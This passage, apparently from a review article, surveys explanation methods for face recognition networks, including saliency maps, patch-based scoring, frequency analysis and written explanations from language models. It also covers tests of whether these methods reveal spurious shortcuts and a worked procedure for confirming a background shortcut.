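For similar regions, FGGB did about as well as CorrRISE on Labeled Faces in the Wild, with a deletion score of 24.2% against 24.5% and an insertion score of 86.3% against 86.8%. For dissimilar regions, it did much better on deletion, at 44.0% against 81.4%. When the researchers removed the pixels that CorrRISE marked as dissimilar, most decisions stayed correct through much of the removal. We would expect this if many of those pixels had little influence on the score, as in the four-region example.

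### When an activation map marks the wrong place

Grad-CAM and related methods trace the score back to one of the network's last layers rather than to the pixels. That layer represents the image on a coarse grid, often 7 by 7 cells. Grad-CAM combines the activity in each cell with the gradient of the score, then enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the photograph. It is very fast, but it needs access to the network's inner layers.

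Enlarging the map assumes that each cell responds to the pixels beneath it. Zhang and Günther tested this by calculating which pixels must change to reduce a single cell's activity to zero. In a small recognition network, the cells responded mostly to fixed areas of the picture. In networks with 50 and 101 layers, cells in the top row of the grid collected information from the middle of the face. Someone looking at an enlarged map could therefore suspect that the network had used the hairline or the wall when it had used the nose.

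Their alternative, FAME, works directly on the pixels. It starts with one of the two photographs, $\bar{x}$, and changes it step by step so that the similarity score $s$ falls:

$$\bar{x} \leftarrow \bar{x} - \frac{1}{255}\cdot\frac{\nabla s}{\max|\nabla s|}$$

Here $\nabla s$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. In each step, the pixel with the strongest effect on the score changes by 1/255, and the others change in proportion to their effects. After 500 steps, the method takes the difference between the altered photograph and the original, and blurs it into a map. To find dissimilar regions, the method changes the photograph to raise the score.

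The technique comes from research on fooling networks with small changes to an image. It finds the pixels where changes lower the score most easily, which may not be the pixels that made the score high. However, FAME tracks the whole score instead of dividing it among the embedding's 512 numbers, so rotating the embeddings does not change its maps.

Zhang and Günther compared five methods on AdaFace networks. The table gives the results for the largest network on two tests, one in which people wear sunglasses and one that compares frontal with profile photographs. The times come from the second test, with each method processing one pair at a time.

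| Method | Sunglasses: deletion | Sunglasses: insertion | Profile: deletion | Profile: insertion | Seconds per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 77.9% | 74.9% | 85.2% | 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM, element by element | 60.4% | 90.1% | 59.3% | 94.4% | 0.7 |
| CorrRISE | 58.4% | 91.2% | 56.3% | 96.1% | 10.6 |
| FGGB | 58.1% | 83.7% | 58.7% | 90.9% | 13.7 |
| FAME | 56.1% | 92.1% | 55.8% | 96.2% | 3.0 |

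FAME has the best scores in all four columns, but its lead over CorrRISE is small, and CorrRISE had the better deletion score on pictures from distant surveillance cameras. The researchers altered only one photograph of each pair and kept the original threshold, so these percentages aren't comparable with those in Lu and colleagues' studies. On neutral, unobstructed faces from the same dataset as the faces with sunglasses, all five methods had deletion scores of 50.6% and insertion scores between 50% and 54%, so that test hardly distinguished them.

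Lu and colleagues presented FGGB as efficient, but it was the slowest method here. It needs a backward pass for each of the 512 numbers, though running the passes together could save time. Zhang and Günther also had to write their own version because no official code was available.

### A matcher whose score is a sum of patches

All these methods try to reconstruct how an existing network arrived at its score. Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025), in *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, instead designed a network, RRFNet, whose score has readable parts. They cut the 112 by 112 crop into overlapping patches and run each patch through the network separately. The average of the patch codes is the embedding of the face. In the version with patches of 28 by 28 pixels, there are 33 patches, and the cosine becomes a sum over all 33 × 33 = 1,089 pairs of patches:

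$$\cos(A,B) = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} f_i^A\cdot f_j^B}{\left\|\sum_i f_i^A\right\|\,\left\|\sum_j f_j^B\right\|}$$

$f_i^A$ is the code of patch $i$ in image A. Each term in the numerator, divided by the denominator, is the amount one pair of patches adds to the score.

Suppose we cut the photographs of two strangers into two patches each, one showing the face and one showing a corner of the background. The face codes are (1, 0, 0) and (0.2, 0.98, 0), and the corner codes are both (0, 0, 0.5) because both corners show the same wall. The score is 0.45/1.25 = 0.36. The faces contribute 0.16 and the corners 0.20, so at a threshold of 0.23 the faces alone don't account for the match.

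A patch's contribution to the score isn't quite the same as the effect of removing it. The two corners contribute 0.20, but removing them lowers the score by only 0.16, from 0.36 to 0.20, because the denominator also shrinks. The decomposition also doesn't separate cues that share a patch. Light from the left falls on every part of the face, so its influence would be spread over all the patches and mixed with the influence of nose and cheek shape.

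RRFNet is about as accurate as ArcFace trained on the same images. Averaged over seven benchmarks, ArcFace scored 95.09%, RRFNet with 28-pixel patches 95.07%, and RRFNet with 56-pixel patches 95.46%. Training on four graphics processors took 81 hours for RRFNet with the smaller patches and 17 hours for ArcFace. On an ordinary processor, RRFNet compares a pair of faces and explains the result in 0.29 seconds, whereas explaining an ArcFace comparison with xFace takes about a minute. The main obstacle to adopting RRFNet is that it can't explain another network's decisions, so an owner has to replace the existing system.

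Ozturk and colleagues also ran deletion and insertion tests, but measured the similarity score at each step instead of accuracy. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, the small-patch version scored 0.199 on deletion and 0.822 on insertion, compared with 0.282 and 0.787 for xFace applied to ArcFace. Blurring the least salient regions in genuine pairs raised some similarity scores, typically when the region contained hair. This is consistent with a changed hairstyle lowering the score, but the overall share of missed matches stayed the same.

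At an earlier stage of their work, they trained a separate network for each patch position, which gives more direct evidence about cues at the edge of the crop. The table shows the accuracy of a network given only a 28-pixel square from an upper corner, which usually contains hair or background. The last two rows are the booking-photograph tests of Wu, Tian and colleagues.

| Test | Upper corner only | Whole crop |
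|---|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 82.5% | 99.8% |
| Beard set against identity | 55.8% | 93.7% |
| Brightness set against identity | 50.0% | 84.4% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The corners of web photographs evidently contain a good deal of information about who is pictured, perhaps through hair, lighting or a shared setting, and a network will learn to use it when it has nothing else to go on. This information is of little use on the booking photographs, though those pairs are also deliberately difficult. The result doesn't show that a network with access to the whole face uses the corners. RRFNet can't, because Ozturk and colleagues excluded them when choosing its patches.

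### Coarse and fine patterns

A saliency map can mark a region such as the mouth, but it isn't suited to blur or compression, which affect the whole crop. In *Beyond Spatial Explanations*, Huber and Damer (2024) therefore divide the image by level of detail instead of by location. Any image can be written as a sum of waves. In a crop of 112 by 112 pixels, a wave of frequency 1 rises and falls once across the image and describes broad shading, while a wave of frequency 56 alternates from pixel to pixel and describes the finest detail.

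Their method uses the Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$, which calculates the strength of each wave. It removes one band of frequencies $B$ from both photographs and turns the result back into images:

$$I_B = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\left(M_B \times \mathcal{F}(I)\right)$$

$M_B$ is 0 for the frequencies in the band and 1 for all others. The influence of the band is the change in the score:

$$h_B = \left|\cos(I, J) - \cos(I_B, J_B)\right|$$

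Here $\cos(I, J)$ is the cosine of the two images' embeddings. The method leaves the average brightness unchanged, repeats the procedure for each band, and shows the influences as a bar chart. A second chart keeps the sign of each change. Like masking, the method requires only the ability to submit altered images. It also takes little computation, because bands four frequencies wide cover the range from 1 to 56 in 14 steps.

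Huber and Damer tried the method on two recognition networks. In their example pairs, frequencies up to about 28 had the most influence and those above 40 had little. When they reduced the resolution of the photographs, the influence moved further towards low frequencies, as expected when fine detail is missing. They also adapted the deletion test by removing frequency bands in order of influence, and the error rates rose faster than when they removed the bands in random order.

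The bars in each chart add up to 1, so they don't show how much the score changed. Frequency bands that change it by 0.02 and 0.01 give the same chart as bands that change it by 0.2 and 0.1. A low-frequency pattern could also be the shape of a cheek or a shadow from a lamp. The chart narrows down the kind of detail a match depended on but doesn't identify the detail itself.

### Do frequencies explain differences between groups?

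*Frequency Matters* applies this method to differences in accuracy between ethnic groups. It uses 24,000 test pairs from Racial Faces in-the-Wild, a benchmark with separate sets of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces. The researchers trained one network on equal numbers of images from all four groups. To make the differences larger, they also trained four networks with a different group left out of each one's training data. The table compares accuracy on each group with and without that group in the training data.

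| Group | All groups in training | This group left out |
|---|---|---|
| African | 92.9% | 80.3% |
| Asian | 93.3% | 84.0% |
| Caucasian | 95.7% | 90.9% |
| Indian | 94.0% | 90.2% |

They then ranked the groups by the average influence of each frequency band. In most of the seven networks, low frequencies mattered more for African faces than for the other groups, and high frequencies mattered more for Asian faces. An AdaFace network was an exception, with high frequencies mattering most for African faces. Leaving African, Caucasian or Indian faces out of the training made low frequencies more important for the omitted group. Leaving out Asian faces reduced the lowest band's influence for that group and increased the influence of another low band.

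The researchers conclude that networks use different frequencies for different groups, and that this may be linked to bias. But the cause could lie in the photographs. Strong under-exposure, for example, removed detail from faces in MORPH. If the African photographs in this benchmark also have less fine detail, a network would have to rely more on coarse patterns, whatever it had learned. The researchers didn't match the groups for exposure. They also warn that networks never see images with missing frequencies during training and may react to them in unusual ways. They leave it to future work to test whether evening out the influence of the frequencies would reduce the differences in accuracy.

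### Explanations in words

For someone without technical training, a sentence is easier to use than a heat map or a bar chart. Estrada-Real and colleagues told four general models to ignore background and clothing, and the models' answers included sentences justifying their scores. One sample answer from Gemma 4 scores a pair 0.55 and lists a similar oval face shape and high cheekbones.

The table compares the models with two face recognition networks on the same 200,000 pairs.

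| Model | Equal error rate | Genuine pairs missed at a false match rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) | 1.30% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-VL (8 billion) | 1.52% | 42.7% |
| Ovis 2.6 (30 billion) | 2.99% | 65.2% |
| InternVL3 (8 billion) | 3.29% | 63.6% |
| MagFace (face recognition) | 5.57% | 6.2% |
| AdaFace (face recognition) | 5.62% | 6.1% |

The general models have lower equal error rates but are much worse at the strict threshold. One reason may be that their scores mostly come in steps of 0.05, which makes it hard to separate the most similar strangers from genuine pairs.

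The results in the first column are less impressive than they look, because the general models received the full photographs of 250 by 250 pixels while the face recognition networks received only tight crops. Human judges had reached 94% accuracy on these photographs without seeing the faces, so the surroundings may have helped the general models despite their instructions. The face recognition networks also did oddly poorly. When Sony and colleagues tested AdaFace on tight crops from this benchmark, it missed just 0.9% of genuine pairs at the same false match rate. Its miss rate here barely changes with the threshold, which suggests that about 6% of the pairs failed for some other reason, such as bad cropping.

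Estrada-Real and colleagues then gave the answers of two models to a third, which produced a final score. When the third model, InternVL3, received only the scores of Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, the equal error rate was 1.17%. When it also received their written justifications, the rate was 1.24%. Other combinations changed similarly little, so the justifications seem to add almost nothing about identity that the scores don't already contain. The researchers argue that the justifications are still valuable for human readers. The best result, 1.08%, came from giving Gemma 4 the photographs along with the scores of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.

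The general model compares the photographs itself, so this approach needs no access to a face recognition network, but its text can't explain why AdaFace or a commercial system matched them. The four models are free to download but take up between 16 and 63 gigabytes, and the researchers ran them on a data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

The text may also explain the model's score poorly. In the sample answer, the score comes before the justification. Such models generate text in order, so the justification can't have influenced the score. Earlier studies found that models sometimes mentioned facial features that nobody could verify in the pictures. No reference answer exists for why two faces look alike, so Estrada-Real and colleagues judged selected explanations by hand, checking among other things whether the features were visible and whether the text compared the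 two faces.

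## Can an explanation reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected?

Nobody has a reference answer for why a network gave two faces a high score, so it is hard to tell a misleading explanation from a good one. This matters most when the cause is a cue that nobody suspected. Someone who already suspects glare on a pair of glasses can check whether the map marks the glasses, but someone without that suspicion has to notice the mark, work out that it stands for glare rather than the eyes behind it, and correctly conclude that the network depends on it. Researchers have tested whether explanations can reveal such cues by constructing cases where they know the answer, mostly using X-rays and images of dogs, skin lesions and everyday objects, and less often faces.

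### Does the map depend on the network at all?

If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on networks that classify everyday objects, clothes and handwritten digits. They replaced a trained network's settings with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network to memorise images with shuffled labels. That network could only guess on new images, so its maps should also differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

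Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which traces the score back to the pixels but discards negative gradients, produced almost the same maps however many layers were random. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without a trained network. The strongest outlines on a face run along the eyes, nostrils and lips, so such a map would look sensible for any face and any network.

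Judging maps by eye can also mislead in less extreme cases. Integrated gradients is a method that adds up the gradients as the picture fades in from a blank one. Its maps still showed the shape of a bird after the researchers randomised several of the network's layers. But the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel raises or lowers the output, no longer agreed with the original map. A viewer who saw only the bird shape could have accepted the map as an explanation of a largely random network.

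Lu and colleagues reported that CorrRISE passed a check of this kind on faces. *When, Where, and Why* (2026) applied one to a model that analyses videos of faces, and the agreement between explanations fell from 1.0 to between −0.12 and −0.22 when the model was random. Passing is necessary, but it shows only that the map depends on the network in some way. The same study found that explanations put 0.80 times as much weight on the image borders as an even spread would, and concluded that the model wasn't exploiting artefacts there. But that is still too much weight to rule out a cue at the borders.

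### What a good deletion or insertion score leaves open

The deletion and insertion tests check whether hiding or adding the marked pixels changes the system's decisions. But a face with a third of its pixels blacked out looks unlike anything in the training data, so accuracy may fall because the picture is strange rather than because the network has lost the information it was using. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) argues that this often makes poor maps rank above better ones.

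*Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the outcome also depends on what fills the hidden area. The fillings that removed information most effectively also made the images unusual the fastest. The insertion test starts from an image that is already unusual, so it favours maps whose first few pixels make the image look normal again. Those pixels may not be the ones that mattered most in the complete image.

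*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) proposes a remedy for general image classifiers. Developers delete patches from half of the training images, so that the network is trained to handle gaps. They can then delete one patch at a time and check whether deleting the patches with the most weight on the map causes the largest drops in the output. This allows a fairer comparison of explanation methods, but it requires retraining, so anyone checking the maps of a matcher already in use would be testing them on a different network.

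Averages can also hide the cases that matter most for finding shortcuts. Suppose a method has a deletion score of 24% on 990 ordinary pairs and 60% on ten pairs that matched because of glare. Its average score is 24.4%, so the method still looks excellent although it fails on every pair with the shortcut.

Even a perfect score would only show that the marked pixels mattered, not why. If a network matches two strangers because a lamp lit both of them from the left, a map that marks their left cheeks is correct about which pixels mattered, but a viewer will probably still think the network compared their cheekbones.

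### An answer key for faces

Williford, May and Byrne (*Explainable Face Recognition*, 2020) created an answer key by changing a known part of the face. They took 561 photographs of 95 people and used software to make eight versions of each, replacing a different region each time, such as the nose or the eyebrows, with invented content. Each version shows a "double" who differs from the real person only in that region.

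In their test, the inpainting game, an explanation method receives three images: a photograph of a person, a second photograph of the same person, and the double made from the second photograph. The method has to mark the pixels in the first photograph that make it match the second photograph better than it matches the double. Those pixels must lie in the altered region, because the second photograph and the double are identical everywhere else.

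To test a map, the researchers keep back an altered version of the first photograph, with the same region changed. They copy the pixels marked on the map from this version into the original, then check whether the network now matches the result to the double. They don't just measure how much of the region the map covers, because some pixels in a nose matter more than others. The table shows how often the match changed to the double for the ResNet-101 network when the maps wrongly marked 1% or 5% of the pixels outside the region.

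| Method | All regions, 1% | All regions, 5% | Eyebrows, 1% | Eyebrows, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISE (hides small patches) | 43.8% | 81.6% | 72.3% | 98.1% |
| Subtree EBP (traces activity back through the network) | 27.4% | 79.2% | 6.5% | 94.2% |
| Contrastive EBP (older tracing method) | 13.2% | 45.4% | 4.0% | 54.3% |

This is good evidence that maps can find a localised feature that a real face recognition network uses. The results also depend heavily on the method. Subtree EBP did badly on eyebrows at the stricter setting, which Williford and colleagues attribute to the network not representing eyebrows separately from eyes.

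However, the answer key covers only some kinds of cue. The researchers had to discard triplets in which the network couldn't tell the person from the double, so the test consists of fairly clear cases. For ResNet-101, 543 of 3,648 triplets remained. Every change is also confined to one part of the face, so the test doesn't cover lighting, compression or the wall.

DISE succeeds partly because of an assumption that would hurt a search for shortcuts. It places its masks where face recognition networks usually respond, mostly around the eyes and nose, and effectively never on the background, which the researchers considered unimportant. This saves time in the inpainting game because the answer is always in the face. But if a network had matched two strangers by the wall behind them, DISE could hardly mark the wall.

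Williford and colleagues also made maps for unaltered photographs. The maps centred on the inner face, and the researchers saw no evidence that the networks used scars, moles or other small marks. This is weak evidence that the networks ignored such marks, since a method that has difficulty separating eyebrows from eyes could easily miss a mole.

### Planting a shortcut and not telling the user

In the inpainting game, the network has learned nothing wrong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, instead trained networks to rely on a shortcut and tested whether explanations would reveal it. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In each case, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. For example, they put a tag on the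 hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty.

Before making any maps, they checked that a network really depended on the cue. For a cue $c$ linked to class $j$, they measured

$$\text{spurious score} = P\left(f(x+c) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\right)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the class the network assigns to an image without the cue, and $x+c$ is the same image with the cue added. If a network assigns 200 untagged X-rays to older age groups and the tag moves 180 of them to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. The researchers counted a network as dependent on the cue if it scored above 0.85 and as clean if it scored below 0.1.

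They compared maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures. As a rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The table gives the averages for the hand X-rays with the tag. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
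|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent network on tagged images, and an ideal map marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean network on tagged images, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dependent and clean networks, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that maps can confirm a visible cue if someone knows to look at images that contain it. But the second row shows that the maps also mark the tag considerably when the network ignores it. With the dog photographs, the gradient maps resembled the ideal map slightly more for the clean network (0.76) than for the dependent one (0.71). A user who suspected the tag could therefore wrongly conclude that a clean network relies on it.

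Guided Backpropagation looks best in the first row, although it had failed the randomisation checks. Both results make sense if the method mostly marks outlines, because a printed tag has sharp edges whether or not the network uses it.

The third row simulates a user who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at ordinary images. Three of the methods produced only weakly similar maps for the two networks, so the shortcut may have left some trace. But a user normally has only one network, and a map of an untagged X-ray can't point to a tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in response that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues, and evaluates them by comparing networks with and without the planted cue. This comparison can show that an explanation contains a trace of the cue, but someone investigating a commercial face matcher would have no version without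 the cue to compare it with.

The blurred background was harder still to detect, and the methods could not reliably reveal it even in images that contained it. This is worrying for face recognition, where blur and lighting are among the spurious cues a model might use.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two explanation methods that don't produce maps. The first, TCAV, measures how strongly a network's output responds to a concept, such as "striped", that the user defines with example images. When the researchers included the tag and the stripes in the list of concepts, TCAV detected them with fewer false alarms than the maps, but its results for the other concepts didn't reveal them. The second method ranks the training images by their influence on a decision. It also helped only if the user already knew the cue and chose an image that contained it.

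Finally, 200 people saw results from networks that classify dog breeds and rated each network from 1 to 5 on whether they would recommend using it. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one group, chosen at random, about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Clean network, no warning | Dependent network, no warning | Clean network, warning | Dependent network, warning |
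|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the dependent network. The explanations helped somewhat, since people who saw SmoothGrad maps or TCAV results rated it a point lower than the clean network. But their median rating for it was 3, the middle of the scale, and an undecided user may well accept the network. Only participants who had both the warning and TCAV results rejected it.

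### A marked cheek can mean several things

When an explanation map highlights a tag on an X-ray, a viewer can recognise the tag as foreign. In face recognition, many spurious cues appear in the same place as legitimate features. If the map highlights a cheek, the model could be using its shape, the texture of the skin or the light falling on it, and the map looks the same in each case. *Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification* (2022) acknowledges a related limit of its own maps, which show only very local similarities and can't reveal shared skin colour or face shape.

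Cues that cover the whole picture are also easy to overlook because each region contributes so little. Suppose a map has 49 cells and the score is the sum of their values. Similar lighting adds 0.20, spread evenly over all the cells, while a similar scar adds 0.05 in one cell. The lighting adds only about 0.004 per cell, so the scar looks about 12 times as strong on the map, even though the lighting adds four times as much to the score.

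Huber and Damer's frequency charts avoid this problem by dividing the image by level of detail, but they don't identify the cue either. Huber and Damer also cite earlier theoretical work that describes a more basic difficulty. As long as a network relies on patterns that people can't perceive, an explanation can't be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) show in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* how far a map-based measure can diverge from a network's behaviour. They studied networks that classify skin lesions as benign or malignant. In the training data, 47% of the benign pictures and none of the malignant ones contained a coloured calibration patch. When the researchers inserted patches into malignant test pictures, ResNet-18's accuracy on those pictures fell from 57% to 37%, so this network clearly depended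 on the patch.

They then made a Grad-CAM map for each neuron in the layer before the output and calculated what fraction of the marked area lay on the patch. If a map marks 40 pixels and 30 of them are on the patch, the neuron's score for that picture is 0.75. The final score is an average over 50 pictures. Calculating it requires an outline of the patch in every picture, so it can only be used for a cue that is already known.

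| Network | Average neuron score | Accuracy on its worst group of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.40 | 37% |
| ResNet-18, output weights retrained on balanced data | 0.39 | 71% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 0.23 | 16% |

Retraining the output weights nearly doubled accuracy on the worst group, while the neurons' average score hardly changed. The maps showed what the neurons responded to, but not how much the decision depended on it. The vision transformer had the lowest average score, so judging by the maps, it would have seemed the least dependent on the patch, yet it also had the lowest accuracy. Le and colleagues suggest that transformers spread information about the patch across the picture. Some face recognition networks are transformers, so a map without an obvious mark is poor evidence that such a network has no shortcut.

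Removing the part of ResNet-18 that dealt with patches also reduced its accuracy on pictures of malignant lesions without patches, from 57% to about 49%. The network had apparently mixed information about the patch with information about the lesion. A face recognition network may mix lighting and cheek shape in the same way. If so, no map of its inner units would separate the two cleanly.

### Combining maps of many faces

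A pattern that recurs in thousands of maps is more informative than a single map, which may be noisy. *FaceX* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) uses such patterns to study networks that classify faces by sex or age rather than comparing two people.

FaceX divides each picture into 19 regions, including hair, lips, earrings, clothes and background. It makes a Grad-CAM map with values from 0 to 1 for each picture and averages the values within each region:

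$$\text{IoR}_r = \frac{1}{N_r}\sum_i \frac{\text{sum of map values in region } r \text{ of picture } i}{\text{number of pixels in region } r \text{ of picture } i}$$

$N_r$ is the number of pictures that contain region $r$. An earring that covers 10 pixels whose values add up to 6 scores 0.6, while a cheek of 1,000 pixels with a total of 300 scores only 0.3, so small accessories can outscore large areas of skin. FaceX also displays the small image patches with the highest values in each region. If the map marks the mouth, for instance, these patches may all show lipstick, which suggests what the network responds to as well as where.

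To test FaceX, Sarridis and colleagues trained 12 networks on photographs in which one attribute, such as blond hair or earrings, matched the person's sex or age group 99% of the time. FaceX gave the region with the planted cue an average rank of 2.25 out of 19. It did worst on the sex classifiers with planted eyeglasses and earrings, where it ranked the correct regions sixth and fifth.

These ranks mean little without a comparison, so the table shows the sex classifiers with a planted cue alongside two ordinary ones, trained on the datasets CelebA and FairFace. The first column comes from a different network in each row.

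| Region | Rank with the cue planted there | Ordinary CelebA network | Ordinary FairFace network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 3 | 18 | 16 |
| Lips | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| Necklace | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Earrings | 5 | 6 | 4 |

The method works well for hair, which rises from 18th to third when hair colour predicts sex. Lips rank first even without a planted cue, possibly because lipstick already correlates with sex in CelebA. Earrings rank higher in the ordinary FairFace network than in the one with planted earrings. Sarridis and colleagues suspect that the network with planted earrings used lipstick, which is correlated with earrings and may be easier to learn. They acknowledge that they lacked a solid ground truth and had to assume that each network would favour the planted cue.

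Among these results, the one on FairFace also comes closest to revealing an unsuspected shortcut. FaceX gave high values to earrings, necklaces and eyeglasses in a network where nobody had planted a cue. The researchers call these potential biases, but they didn't test whether removing the accessories from the pictures changed the predictions.

The same approach could help with face matchers. A bright upper corner in the map of one false match may be noise, but it is worth investigating if it appears in a third of all false matches and in few other pairs with similar scores. This would work only for cues that occur in many errors and in roughly the same place in the picture.

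### Do the words describe the matcher or the photographs?

A sentence can name a cue such as "both faces are lit from the left", which a map can't. But the model that writes the sentence often has no access to the matcher's computation. Sony and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok-4 to explain AdaFace's decisions about pairs of photographs. GPT-4o wrote about eyebrows, wrinkles, hairlines and jaws, and sometimes corrected AdaFace's errors. Those corrections are useful as a second opinion, but they describe the photographs rather than the reason for AdaFace's mistake.

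When a general model compares the faces itself, its explanation could in principle reflect its own reasons. Estrada-Real and colleagues examined cases in which such models were confidently wrong. Gemma gave two different people a score of 0.92, and its explanation cited nearly identical eyes, noses and mouths. The researchers found this explanation specific and consistent with the pictures. Each statement may be true of both faces without being the reason for the score.

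For another false match, the model Ovis generated an explanation stating that small differences in lighting and image quality did not significantly affect its assessment. Readers can't tell from the text whether this is true, just as they can't tell from it whether a model ignored the background.

The texts did help with one kind of error. Two models rejected a genuine pair, and InternVL3's explanation was that one face was male and the other female. One of the photographs contained a second person, so the models had probably compared the wrong face. A score alone would not have suggested this, and an operator could check it by cropping the photograph.

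Training a model to explain matches doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *VerLM* (2026) presents a model that decides whether two photographs show the same person and explains its decision in words. According to Estrada-Real and colleagues, another language model wrote the descriptions it learned from, and the developers didn't analyse how often it invents features. Models that look for faked faces have a similar weakness. *Beyond Generation* (2026) cites earlier studies showing that such models can justify a verdict by pointing to a distortion that isn't in the picture.

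*Found in Translation* (2025) uses a safer method. It measures how much each area of the face contributes to the matcher's score, then has a language model put the table of measurements into words. The text describes the matcher if the measurements are right and the language model reports them correctly. But it can only show that the cheeks, for example, contributed, because the table doesn't record whether their shape or the light on them was responsible.

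### Do maps help people who compare faces?

In police work, a trained examiner may review the candidates a system returns, and a map could draw the examiner's attention to a suspicious area. There is little direct evidence on whether this improves the examiner's decisions. *Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification* planned to give people maps for difficult pairs but left this to future work. Estrada-Real and colleagues also leave open how much their written explanations improve human understanding.

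Results from other tasks give some reason for doubt. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) cite a large user study by Nguyen and colleagues in which maps helped people with image tasks no more than similar training images did. Face maps may also give examiners little new information. Williford and colleagues note that maps for pairs of faces nearly always highlight the eyes and nose, while examiners work through a long list of features that includes scars and blemishes.

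A convincing study would give examiners pairs that a system had matched because of a planted cue, along with pairs of strangers who really look alike. Some examiners would see the real maps, some would see maps taken from other pairs, and some would see none. If the real maps helped, the examiners who saw them should reject more false matches without rejecting more genuine ones. The study needs the maps from other pairs because any coloured overlay might make people look more carefully or trust the system more.

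## How can a suspected shortcut be confirmed and removed?

A map or a written explanation may suggest that a system matched two strangers because of the wall behind them. To confirm this, someone has to make a controlled image change, in this case an edit to the wall alone, and see whether the score changes.

### Vary the cue, then vary the person

Take two photographs of one person from different days, and place each in front of wall 1 and then wall 2. This gives two versions of the pair with matching walls and two with different walls. Then do the same with photographs of two strangers. If $s_{12}$ is the average score with wall 1 in the first photograph and wall 2 in the second, the effect of sharing a wall is

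$$\Delta = \frac{s_{11}+s_{22}}{2} - \frac{s_{12}+s_{21}}{2}$$

The effect of a matching wall needs to be calculated separately for genuine and impostor pairs. A network that uses the wall as evidence of identity will score both kinds of pair higher when the walls match. The higher scores look like an improvement for genuine pairs, so a test without impostor pairs would make the shortcut seem useful.

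The formula averages over both versions of the cue because one of them may change the scores by itself. Suppose two strangers score 0.04 on average when both photographs are well lit, 0.12 when both are dark, and 0.08 when only one is dark. The matched pairs then average 0.08, the same as the mixed pairs, so $\Delta$ is 0. Each dark photograph raises the score, but having two adds nothing beyond their separate effects. If the mixed pairs scored 0.02 instead, $\Delta$ would be 0.06, and the network would seem to use brightness as a cue. This reasoning assumes that each dark photograph adds a fixed amount, which is only roughly true.

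The next step is to keep the wall the same and change the person. The difference between the score for two photos of one person and the score for photos of two strangers, all taken in front of the same wall, gives a scale for judging $\Delta$.

### A complete test of one wall

Suppose a company suspects that its login system confuses colleagues who sit in front of the same striped wall. It takes two photographs of each of 500 people, cuts out the heads with segmentation software, and pastes them onto the striped wall and a plain one. It then runs the edited pictures through the system's usual detection and cropping, since the wall matters only if some of it remains after the crop. The results below are invented. The error rates assume a threshold of 0.23 and bell-shaped score distributions, with standard deviations of 0.12 for genuine pairs and 0.06 for impostor pairs.

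| Pair | Average score, same wall | Average score, different walls | Errors, same wall | Errors, different walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.06% missed | 0.18% missed |
| Two strangers | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.62% falsely matched | 0.08% falsely matched |

Having the same wall in the background of both photos adds an average of 0.04 to the score, while changing the person lowers it by an average of 0.54. Although the wall's average effect is small, it makes two strangers about eight times as likely to match at the threshold. The company should therefore report error rates at the threshold it uses.

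The company also needs to rule out other explanations. Swapping the wall might alter 15% of the crop by an average of 40 grey levels, and any change of that size may affect the score. As a control, the company can keep the walls the same and alter an equal area of hair and neck by the same amount in one photograph. If the strangers' scores fall just as much, the effect is not specific to the wall.

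Cutting and pasting can also leave visible edges or odd colours. To measure their effect, the company can cut out each head, paste it back onto its original background, and compare the scores with those from the untouched photograph. If cutting and pasting alone changes scores by 0.03, a wall effect of 0.04 is hard to interpret.

The 500 people provide about 125,000 impostor pairs but only 500 genuine pairs, far too few to measure a miss rate of 0.06%. The impostor pairs are also not independent, because each person appears in 499 of them. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* handles a similar problem by resampling people with replacement 200 times and recalculating the difference between two compression settings each time. In eight of its 12 comparisons, the resulting range of differences included zero.

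Lighting is harder to test than a background wall because the editing software has to redraw the face itself. Photographing each volunteer under two different lamps in turn avoids this but takes more work.

### Swapping eyes, noses and mouths

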